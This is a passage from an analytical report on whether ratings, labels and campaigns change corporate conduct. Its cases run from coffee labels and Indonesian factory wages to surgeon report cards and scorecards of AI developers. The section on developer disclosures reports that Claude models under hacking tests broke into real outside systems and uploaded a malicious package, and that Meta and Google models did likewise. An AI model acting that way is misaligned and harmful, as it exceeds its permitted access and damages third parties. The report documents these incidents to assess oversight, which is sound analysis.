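Buyers nevertheless paid sellers more in the market full of unproven claims than in the market with none, but the charities got no significant benefit. Etilé and Teyssier call this a halo effect, in which the mere presence of a label makes a product seem better. The buyers in Heijnen's model would have ignored such labels.

The warnings reduced sales only briefly. In the round when a warning appeared, the exposed seller's market share was 8.8%, compared with 13.7% for sellers without one. That loss of about a third is half of what the coin-tossing activist needs. Where buyers could recognise sellers, exposure in one round had no significant effect on sales in the next. In Calveras and Ganuza's model, a low chance of exposure is enough to stop firms investing, and here buyers also had short memories.

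The draft concluded that claims by recognisable sellers carried some information, since goods without a claim brought the charities almost nothing. The published article, *Signalling corporate social responsibility* (2016), concludes that only third-party certification separates good products from bad. Both versions favour the certifier, since its checks were free and never wrong. Marschlich and Hurtado's *The effect of third-party certifications on corporate social responsibility communication authenticity* (2025) tests whether a nonprofit's certification makes people less sceptical of a company's claims. But scepticism is an attitude, and the coffee surveys suggest that attitudes are a poor guide to purchases.

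### How prices undo part of a buyer's restraint

Even if a buyer cares, believes the report and stops buying, the harm may fall by less than her own cut in purchases would suggest. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2023) shows why this is true even of one person in a huge market.

Imagine that if the price of a damaging product fell by one cent, producers would make 600 fewer units and buyers would want 400 more. Someone who gives up 10 units leaves 10 unsold, so the price slips by a hundredth of a cent. At that price producers make 6 units fewer and other people buy 4 more. Total output falls by 6, not 10. If the market were ten times bigger, her effect on the price would be ten times smaller, but ten times as many people would respond to it, and the answer would still be 6. In general the share of her restraint that survives is

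*s*/(*s* + *d*),

where *s* is the cut in output and *d* the extra purchases that follow a small fall in price. Kaufmann and colleagues call the lost part dampening. It is small when producers can easily adjust their output, and large when they cannot.

The same two responses determine who bears a sales tax, and the lost share equals the share of the tax that falls on producers, so studies of taxes can be used to estimate it. The estimates are 20% for carbon taxes on fuel in Finland, 30% for a range of energy-using products in the United States, and 66 to 94% for value-added tax in the European Union. A driver who gives up ten litres of fuel might therefore reduce total consumption by eight litres or, if the highest figure applied, by 0.6 litres. Kaufmann and colleagues think the true losses are probably higher for worldwide harms such as carbon emissions, because producers can sell in another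 country.

A buyer who understands that part of a cut in emissions can be undone has less reason to hold back from buying. In a survey of 2,000 American consumers, the median person valued a one-ton reduction in carbon dioxide at $50. If 20% of any cut is undone, that person should treat a one-ton cut as worth $40, and if 94% is undone, as worth $3.

Choosing a clean product over a damaging one may not reduce harm at all. Suppose the two are equally good to use, the supply of the clean one is fixed, and everyone buys whichever is cheaper, so that the prices are equal. If one buyer insists on a clean unit, someone else gets a damaging one, and total harm is the same. Even a buyer who cares about the harm then sees no point in paying extra, so makers of the clean product earn no premium. In the simplest version of the model, where each person buys one unit, this outcome is always a possible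 equilibrium.

The problem does not arise in the 100-buyer example because its prices are fixed. If buyers in the example believed that others would undo 40% of any switch, the most they would pay for a clean product would fall from 4 to 2.4. The activist could then keep both firms clean only if no buyer would pay more than about 3.5 to stay with a favourite firm, down from a limit of a little under 6.

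The survey covered eight products and asked about both cutting consumption and switching, for instance from new clothes to second-hand ones. For cutting back, 43% of respondents expected others to offset their restraint at least partly. For switching, 34% expected an offset, and most of those expected it to be complete. But 54% believed that a change in their own purchases would change the total one for one. Most respondents also cared about the overall result, not just their own part in it, so these beliefs should affect what they do.

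An activist campaigning against a single product benefits from the 54%, who will give up more than they would if they understood the market. When a clean product and a damaging one are both on sale, the same belief can backfire. If the supply of the clean product cannot grow, people who buy more of it because they think it does no harm leave others to buy the damaging one. A certifier avoids this only if the demand it creates leads someone to produce more cleanly. If it merely finds buyers for forests or farms that were already clean, it does little more than change who buys from them.

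## Do rated firms improve their conduct or only their scores?

A firm can raise its grade without behaving better. To tell whether conduct changed, a researcher needs a measure that does not come from the rater and a comparison group of similar firms that the rater did not grade or the campaign did not target. Few studies have both.

### Pay in Indonesian shoe and clothing factories

In 1992 Harper's Magazine published a short article on Nike's Indonesian suppliers by Jeff Ballinger, who had studied their workers. Television and newspapers then covered the issue, and campaigners pressed Nike, Reebok and Adidas over pay and conditions. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted regions and industries before and after the campaigns began. As Abito and colleagues noted, wages rose without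 a significant loss of jobs. However, investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close.

At the same time as the campaigns, Indonesia's minimum wage roughly doubled in real terms after the United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges. The table shows production workers' average yearly pay in 1996 dollars, based on *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), an earlier paper by the same economists.

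| Plants | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile, shoe and clothing exporters | 623 | 886 | 42% |
| Domestic textile, shoe and clothing plants | 459 | 613 | 34% |
| Exporters in other industries | 824 | 905 | 10% |
| Domestic plants in other industries | 483 | 661 | 37% |

Pay at the shoe and clothing exporters rose by 32 percentage points more than at other exporters, which suggests the campaigns had a large effect. But it rose by only 8 points more than at domestic plants in the same industries, which suggests a much smaller one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the campaigns. A higher minimum wage raises pay most for the worst-paid workers, so it would have raised pay faster in shoe factories than in better-paying export industries even without the campaigns.

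Harrison and Scorse looked only at foreign-owned and exporting plants that made textiles, shoes and clothing, and found that pay rose 20 to 25% more in the districts where activists concentrated. Skilled workers in those districts gained nothing extra, which makes it less likely that the districts were just booming.

The minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, but the campaigns caused no such loss. According to *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), targeted plants were more likely to close, and hiring at the surviving plants made up for the lost jobs. The new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost theirs, so some workers may have been worse off even though total employment held steady.

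The 2004 paper also uses a model of minimum-wage enforcement to explain why a plant might pay more. Underpaying is worthwhile for the plant only if the saving in wages outweighs the risk of fines or lost orders.

A famous brand saves little by paying low factory wages and loses a lot if it is exposed. In 1998 factory labour made up about 4% of the cost of a $90 Nike shoe, so doubling wages would have added about $3.60. Harrison and Scorse suspect that campaigns may achieve less in industries with thin profit margins and no well-known brands.

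The data stop in 1996 because the currency crisis of 1997 made later changes too hard to interpret. By 2005 Nike and others had begun moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia, so the gains may not have lasted. These papers measure pay, jobs and the plants' finances, so they don't show whether hours or safety improved too.

### Polluters with bad grades

Rating companies grade hundreds of firms at once, which gives researchers more to compare than campaigns against a few targets. KLD Research & Analytics, an American company, began grading firms' social and environmental conduct for investors in the early 1990s. Its grades were among the first ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings.

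Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, followed several hundred firms after an agency graded their environmental conduct. Firms with poor initial grades later improved more than other firms. Most of the difference came from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply. Some of the difference may be ordinary recovery, since a firm graded just after an unusually bad year will tend to look better later anyway.

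Comparing rated firms with unrated ones helps with this problem. In a 2015 study, Sharkey and Bromley tracked the pounds of toxic emissions from chemical makers, mines, electrical utilities and waste companies, comparing firms that KLD added to its list between 2001 and 2004 with firms that stayed off it. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that firms cut their emissions after KLD rated them, whatever grade they received. If so, knowing that they are being watched may influence firms as much as the shame of a low grade.

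Sharkey and Bromley also asked how a firm responds when more of its peers are rated. If unrated firms clean up because their competitors are under scrutiny, the gap between rated and unrated firms understates the effect of the ratings.

Favourable ratings can lead firms to do less. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises a study that found this pattern in KLD's early ratings. The study covered 379 firms from the 1990s, and their charitable giving fell by 25% after high marks for philanthropy, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where the two researchers work.

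One explanation is that firms make less effort when their reputation is already good, as in Abito and colleagues' model. The business school suggests another, that a company may not welcome praise for something society does not value. If praise makes firms relax, it will keep doing so, but if it embarrassed them, the effect should fade once the public comes to share the rater's values. The result may not apply to pollution, because a company can cut charitable giving from one year to the next more easily than it can remove a cleaner boiler.

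A better grade is evidence of better conduct only if grades track conduct. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's environmental grades, which listed "strengths" and "concerns" separately, with pollution and regulatory violations. Concerns summarised a firm's past record fairly well, and firms with more of them polluted slightly more in later years. Strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations, so a firm could collect them without becoming cleaner.

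### Surgeons who chose their patients

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from American heart surgery, where state governments, not activists, did the grading. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states made participation compulsory and adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were.

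Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used the Medicare records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere. They judged how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the year before treatment. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% healthier relative to those in other states. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals have little choice about admitting, did not, so the surgeons had changed whom they operated on. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

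The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, and waited longer for treatment. Their treatment also became more expensive, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 points, from 9.4%. The evidence on deaths is weaker because only one version of the analysis found a significant rise among sicker patients.

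Yet the report cards looked successful among people who had bypass surgery. Their death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, and earlier studies of New York had credited the report cards with better care. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 1,000 people have heart attacks, and 800 of them are otherwise fairly healthy. Surgery cuts the risk of death from 3% to 2% for these 800 and from 30% to 20% for the other 200. The surgeons can operate on 600 people.

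| | Before the report cards | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on healthier patients | 400 | 500 |
| Operations on sicker patients | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths among patients who had surgery | 48 (8%) | 30 (5%) |
| Deaths among all 1,000 | 60 | 69 |

Adjusting for illness would remove the problem only if the state knew everything the surgeon knows. A state can record that a patient has diabetes, but the surgeon can also see how severe it is and choose the milder cases. Dranove and colleagues add that weaker surgeons have a particular reason to avoid sick patients, because their results on easy cases look almost as good as those of the best surgeons. Even with a fair adjustment, luck still affects the figures, and a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients in case a few deaths put him at the bottom of the list.

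The report cards did some good, because sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave them better care. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cards harmed patients overall in these years. When they used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients was statistically significant, but the rise in spending no longer was.

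### When only part of the work counts

Firms can shift effort between tasks much as the surgeons shifted it between patients. Suppose a paper company has ten people working on its environmental conduct. They can reduce pollution, which a rater scores, or trace where suppliers get their wood, which nobody scores. On either task, *n* people prevent 20*n* − *n*² units of harm, so each extra person achieves less than the one before. The company values every unit of harm prevented at 1, perhaps because its managers care, so it puts five people on each task and prevents 75 + 75 = 150 units.

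Now a rating makes each person working on pollution, the scored task, worth an extra 8 to the company, because customers or investors follow the grades. The company moves people to that task until moving another would bring no gain.

| | People on the scored task | People on the unscored task | Harm prevented by the scored task | Harm prevented by the unscored task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
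| No rating | 5 | 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Rating, fixed team of ten | 7 | 3 | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Rating, company can hire at a cost of 10 per person | 9 | 5 | 99 | 75 | 174 |

If the company's team is fixed, the scored task takes people from the unscored one. The grade correctly shows that pollution has fallen, but the company does more harm than before. If the company can hire, it can staff both tasks, and the rating only does good. The rating's effect therefore depends largely on whether both tasks need something the firm cannot easily expand, such as the attention of a few senior managers.

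A rating can also lead a company to work on a problem it has neglected. If the company had started with three people on pollution and seven on wood, moving two from wood to pollution would have raised the total from 142 to 150. Something like this may have happened in Indonesia. American groups had complained to their government about seven violations of labour rights, including restrictions on strikes and on the right to organise. Pay was not one of the seven, but Harrison and Scorse report that the Indonesian government raised wages instead of making the broader reforms. This was partly a way of avoiding the complaints, but it was worth something to striking workers, who had been demanding the legal minimum wage.

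The same arithmetic shows how competent raters can disagree. Suppose company A has seven people working on pollution and three on wood, company B has the reverse, and company C has five on each. A rater who measures pollution ranks them A, C, B, and one who measures wood ranks them B, C, A. Both rankings are accurate, but neither puts C first, even though C prevents the most harm. Averaging the two scores puts C first with 75, against 71 for the others. When ESG raters disagree, an investor therefore needs to know whether they measured the same conduct. If they did, at least one of them is wrong, but if they didn't, the investor learns more from both scores than from either one.

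### Choosing what can be proved

A firm may also choose a less effective way of doing good because it can prove the result. In *Preference for Verifiability*, Rommeswinkel (2026) models a company with a fixed budget for cutting carbon emissions. It can plant trees, buy renewable energy certificates (which pay for clean electricity elsewhere), or make its own factories more efficient. The results depend on whether certificates are plentiful or scarce, and on whether buying them pushes other customers towards dirtier electricity. The table shows the emissions avoided, in megatons.

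| Programme | Certificates plentiful, others switch to dirtier power | Certificates plentiful, nobody switches | Certificates scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Renewable energy certificates | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Efficiency | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the chances of the three situations are 10%, 80% and 10%. Renewable energy certificates then avoid 87 megatons on average, trees 64 and efficiency 40. But nobody can measure one company's effect on the atmosphere, so a company that wants to prove its good conduct counts only the worst result that fits its evidence, since a sceptic would have to concede that much. If it can prove nothing about the situation, trees and certificates each count for 10 megatons and efficiency counts for 40. The company therefore picks efficiency, which avoids the least on average.

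Better evidence changes the company's choice. If the company can show that certificates were plentiful whenever that was true, then in those cases it can count on at least 70 from planting trees and at least 60 from buying renewable energy certificates, so it plants trees. If a study could also show when nobody had switched to dirtier power, the company would buy the renewable energy certificates instead.

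Rommeswinkel contrasts this company with one that wants to avoid blame and points to the best result that its critics cannot rule out. When nothing can be proved, that company buys renewable energy certificates, because nobody can show that they did not avoid 100 megatons of emissions. Here the greenwasher makes the best choice by accident. But it would buy the certificates even if others were likely to switch to dirtier power, in which case trees would usually do better. A firm's sincerity is therefore a poor guide to its results when outsiders can check so little.

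More transparency can even make things worse. Suppose efficiency is not available and renewable energy certificates avoid slightly more than trees when certificates are scarce, 10.5 megatons instead of 10. If nothing is provable, the company compares these worst cases and buys the certificates. Suppose a new test then reveals only whether others have switched to dirtier power. When they have, the company can prove a reduction of 70 megatons with trees but only 60 with certificates, so it chooses trees, and the average reduction drops from 87 to 64. Only full knowledge of the result rules out losses of this kind. Rommeswinkel notes that taxes on fossil fuels and efficiency mandates avoid the problem because they reward or require actions directly, whatever anyone can prove about the results.

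The paper is purely theoretical, and both companies are extreme cases, since a real company would consider the likely result as well as the one it can prove. But certifiers decide what is easy to prove, so a label that verifies only tree planting gives an honest company a reason to plant trees.

### What separates better conduct from better scores

Conduct clearly improved in the Indonesian factories, at least on pay. The main difference from heart surgery is that surgeons could choose their patients, while factories could not choose which workers counted in their wage figures. Those figures came from a mandatory government survey of almost all the country's manufacturers, though a factory could still misreport its wages. A company can select what counts, as the surgeons did, by selling its dirtiest mill, which improves its record but leaves the mill running. Dranove and colleagues detected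 the surgeons' selection by counting all heart attack patients. The equivalent for mills is to track the harm done by the whole industry as well as each company's grade.

Whether firms improve their conduct also depends on what it costs them. Nike could afford its suppliers' higher wages, and the poorly graded polluters that improved most included those for which improvement was cheap. Where good conduct is expensive and a better score is easy to get, a rater should expect firms to improve mostly their scores. Making false scores harder to get can help, as it did when Gujarat's regulator had a separate agency remeasure some of the plants.

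The firms that improved also faced legal pressure. Indonesia was raising its minimum wage, and the polluters that responded most to poor grades were in heavily regulated industries. Perhaps regulation makes managers take a bad grade more seriously because they fear an inspection will follow. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what ratings would achieve in an industry with few rules.

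The long-run effects could be better or worse than these results. Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after the report cards began, which was too little time for most weak surgeons to retrain or leave, and they accept that the long-run benefits may be large. But firms also need time to learn which parts of a score are easiest to raise.

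## What can scorecards of AI developers see, and who acts on them?

Until recently, few rules governed AI development. In December 2025 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The developers' safety work is a credence attribute. Chatbot users can judge the answers they get, but they cannot tell how hard the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release, or what the staff did when a test went wrong. Several outside groups now grade this conduct and publish the results.

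### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities, and Current Harms covers the harm its products have done. Safety Frameworks covers its written rules for handling severe risks. Existential Safety covers whether it has a plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other two domains are Governance and Accountability, which includes whistleblower protection, and Information Sharing.

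The institute's staff collected documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven academics and policy experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and weighed the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

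The table compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Letter grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
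| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, and their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of the changes look larger in the letter grades than in the scores. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, and the July report's text still gives it a C+. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions, so small changes in score mean little, though xAI's fall of 0.52 is harder to dismiss.

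The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic came top with a C, the other five got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all improved since then. In early December, the Future of Life Institute still listed the July 2026 edition as its latest.

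### What the other raters count

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies only on whether they have disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models, such as the data and computing power used to build them. A company earns credit for publishing its energy use whether the figure is high or low, so a high score is not evidence of safe conduct. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started the index in 2023. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, when IBM scored 95, the highest ever, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

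SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, grades only safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 51%, so companies could write much better frameworks using only commitments that others have already made.

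| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI's score | Position in the Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle group |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Not scored | Middle group |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not scored | Middle group |
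| Mistral | 0.33 | Not scored | Bottom group |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both safety scorecards, and xAI does badly on all three scorecards. Google DeepMind and Meta change places between the first two columns, but their SaferAI scores differ by only one percentage point. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the AI Safety Index also counts safety research and other work. DeepSeek does much better on transparency than on safety, which is possible because the transparency and safety scorecards measure different conduct.

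The two scorecards' agreement on the top-ranked developers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute took both its Safety Frameworks indicators and the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but if SaferAI misread a framework, both scorecards could repeat the mistake.

### Raters with aims of their own

Unlike the auditors whom polluting plants in Gujarat used to hire, these raters don't need a company's permission to grade it. But they do have other ties and aims. SaferAI helped the company G42 write its framework, which then ranked third of the 12 with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help in a footnote. A group that knows the criteria can easily help a client meet them, so the score may be accurate and still be weak evidence of G42's conduct. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after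 the team had settled all the Transparency Index scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

The Future of Life Institute is an activist in this report's sense. According to Cumming's page, it started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and its projects include a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until it is controllable and has public support. The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for endorsing that statement and for answering the institute's survey. Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing therefore partly measure whether a company agrees or cooperates with the institute that rates it.

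Such a group might not give any developer a good grade. The reviewers assign the grades, but the institute chose them, and some of them campaign too. A rater that objects to the whole industry may grade every company too harshly and still rank them honestly, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem about comparative statements suggests. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is therefore more informative than the fact that no company got a B.

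### How much of a grade records conduct

Four of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are safety benchmarks, standard tests that outside groups run on a company's models. At least 14 record whether a document, signature or completed form exists, such as the company's published standing instructions for its model or its signature on the European Union's code of practice. Most of the rest concern the company's conduct, but the reviewers often learn about it from the company's own account. For example, they give credit for tests of dangerous abilities even when only the developer saw the tests.

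The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It cannot grade how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) also notes that all company assessments depend on how much companies reveal about their internal practices.

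Lawsuits and newspapers fill some of the gaps. The reviewers considered reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, and lawsuits over suicides that allegedly involved OpenAI's chatbot. This evidence doesn't come from the companies, but it appears only after the harm and is often unproven.

SaferAI's scores measure conduct less directly, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately grade only what a company promises in its framework. A careful company with a brief framework can score below a careless one with a long framework. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final version of the framework, released a month later, no longer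 contained them.

Some newer scorecards test the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with the worst results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to make each of four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer cannot improve such results by writing a better policy. But these tests show how a model behaves, not how its developer handles unreleased models. The AI Safety Index has the opposite limit, because its scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use (*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, eWeek, 2026).

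### What developers themselves revealed

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

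Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

None of this affected the grades, since the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The reviewers had already noticed that they could see little of what happens inside the companies before a release. Only OpenAI said how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

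Self-reporting can mislead anyone who treats bad news as a sign of bad conduct. Suppose two developers run equally risky tests, but only one searches its records for break-ins and publishes what it finds. That developer has four incidents on its record and the other has none, so buyers who prefer a clean record reward the developer that didn't look. In the model of how accurate information must be, a firm has less reason to invest when clean firms also get bad news. Here the careful firm could get more bad news than the careless one. The AI Safety Index does give credit for reporting serious incidents, but that is only one of its 37 indicators.

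Employees are another possible source of information. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

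Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to control the sharing of sensitive information, even with an evaluator it works with. But the dismissals could reduce what outsiders learn even if OpenAI's account is correct. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may tell evaluators less.

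The scorecards had shown warning signs in this area before the dispute. In July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI a C for governance. They credited it with being one of only two companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, but judged that its record didn't match the policy. All 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

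### How developers responded to their grades

Companies have answered raters' questions, but not consistently. Five of eight took part in the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine did for the July edition. xAI had answered before but did not reply in 2026.

The Transparency Index lost more of its participants. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own reports in 2025, while the researchers had to write Anthropic's. Anthropic did answer the institute's survey.

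This index also provides the clearest evidence that a scorecard changed what developers did. After its first edition, Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports and discussed them with the companies' employees for months. In 2024 the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Scores fell in 2025, partly because the indicators became stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

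Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a scorecard can bring the worst companies up to the average and then have no further effect. The theory of who reports what is consistent with this, since exposure drives away a firm's customers only if they expected better of it.

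Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index shows how hard it is to interpret an improved grade. Between December and July, its grades rose for risk assessment, its safety framework, governance and information sharing, but its grade for Current Harms, the domain closest to results, fell from D+ to D-. The reviewers credited Meta with running more tests, so the improvement is probably more than paperwork. The lower Current Harms grade may come from the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

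By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also diluted or dropped their strongest promises, which were to pause if a model approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said the companies were now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe", according to the Future of Life Institute.

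Companies can defend a conditional pledge by arguing that a developer that pauses alone lets a less careful rival take the lead. But if every company makes its caution depend on the others, each can cite the rest as its reason for going ahead. This is the bad outcome of the 100-buyer example, in which no firm gains by being clean alone.

The grades barely reflected this retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. A framework can become more detailed while its central promise becomes weaker, and a single grade combines both changes. SaferAI's scores cannot show the effect of Anthropic's change, because Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025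 version of its framework.

Mistral responded by telling Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises developers of open-weight models. This is a fair criticism of some indicators. One is whether a company prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But Mistral lost marks mainly for not doing things that any company could do. It has published no safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had promised to publish one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Meta, which has also released open-weight models, has published a framework.

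### First in the class and "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, whose institute had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they are unlikely to have all had the same complaint. The centre's *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within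 a week.

Anthropic's position is that the whole industry should slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The dispute is therefore largely about what one company owes the public while no such laws exist.

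A ranking can show that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals without showing that it is careful enough. The panel that ranked it first also gave it a D+ for Existential Safety. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) makes a related point about Anthropic's reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Amodei has said that he does not know how the military used Anthropic's system and that a human made the final decision. Such a case can have only a limited effect on the overall score. If Anthropic's grade for Current Harms fell from B- to F and nothing else changed, its overall score would fall from 2.66 to 2.21, and it would rank second instead of first.

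### Customers and investors

A scorecard can change a developer's conduct through customers only if enough of them switch. The scorecards do not record sales, so they cannot show whether any customer changed supplier because of a grade. An experiment like the one with Fair Trade coffee could test this, for example by showing safety grades to some business customers but not others when they choose a model.

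The three highest scorers in the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Their customers may ask for this information before signing a contract. These companies may also find it easier to publish, because they are further from the race to build the most powerful models and so have fewer secrets to protect.

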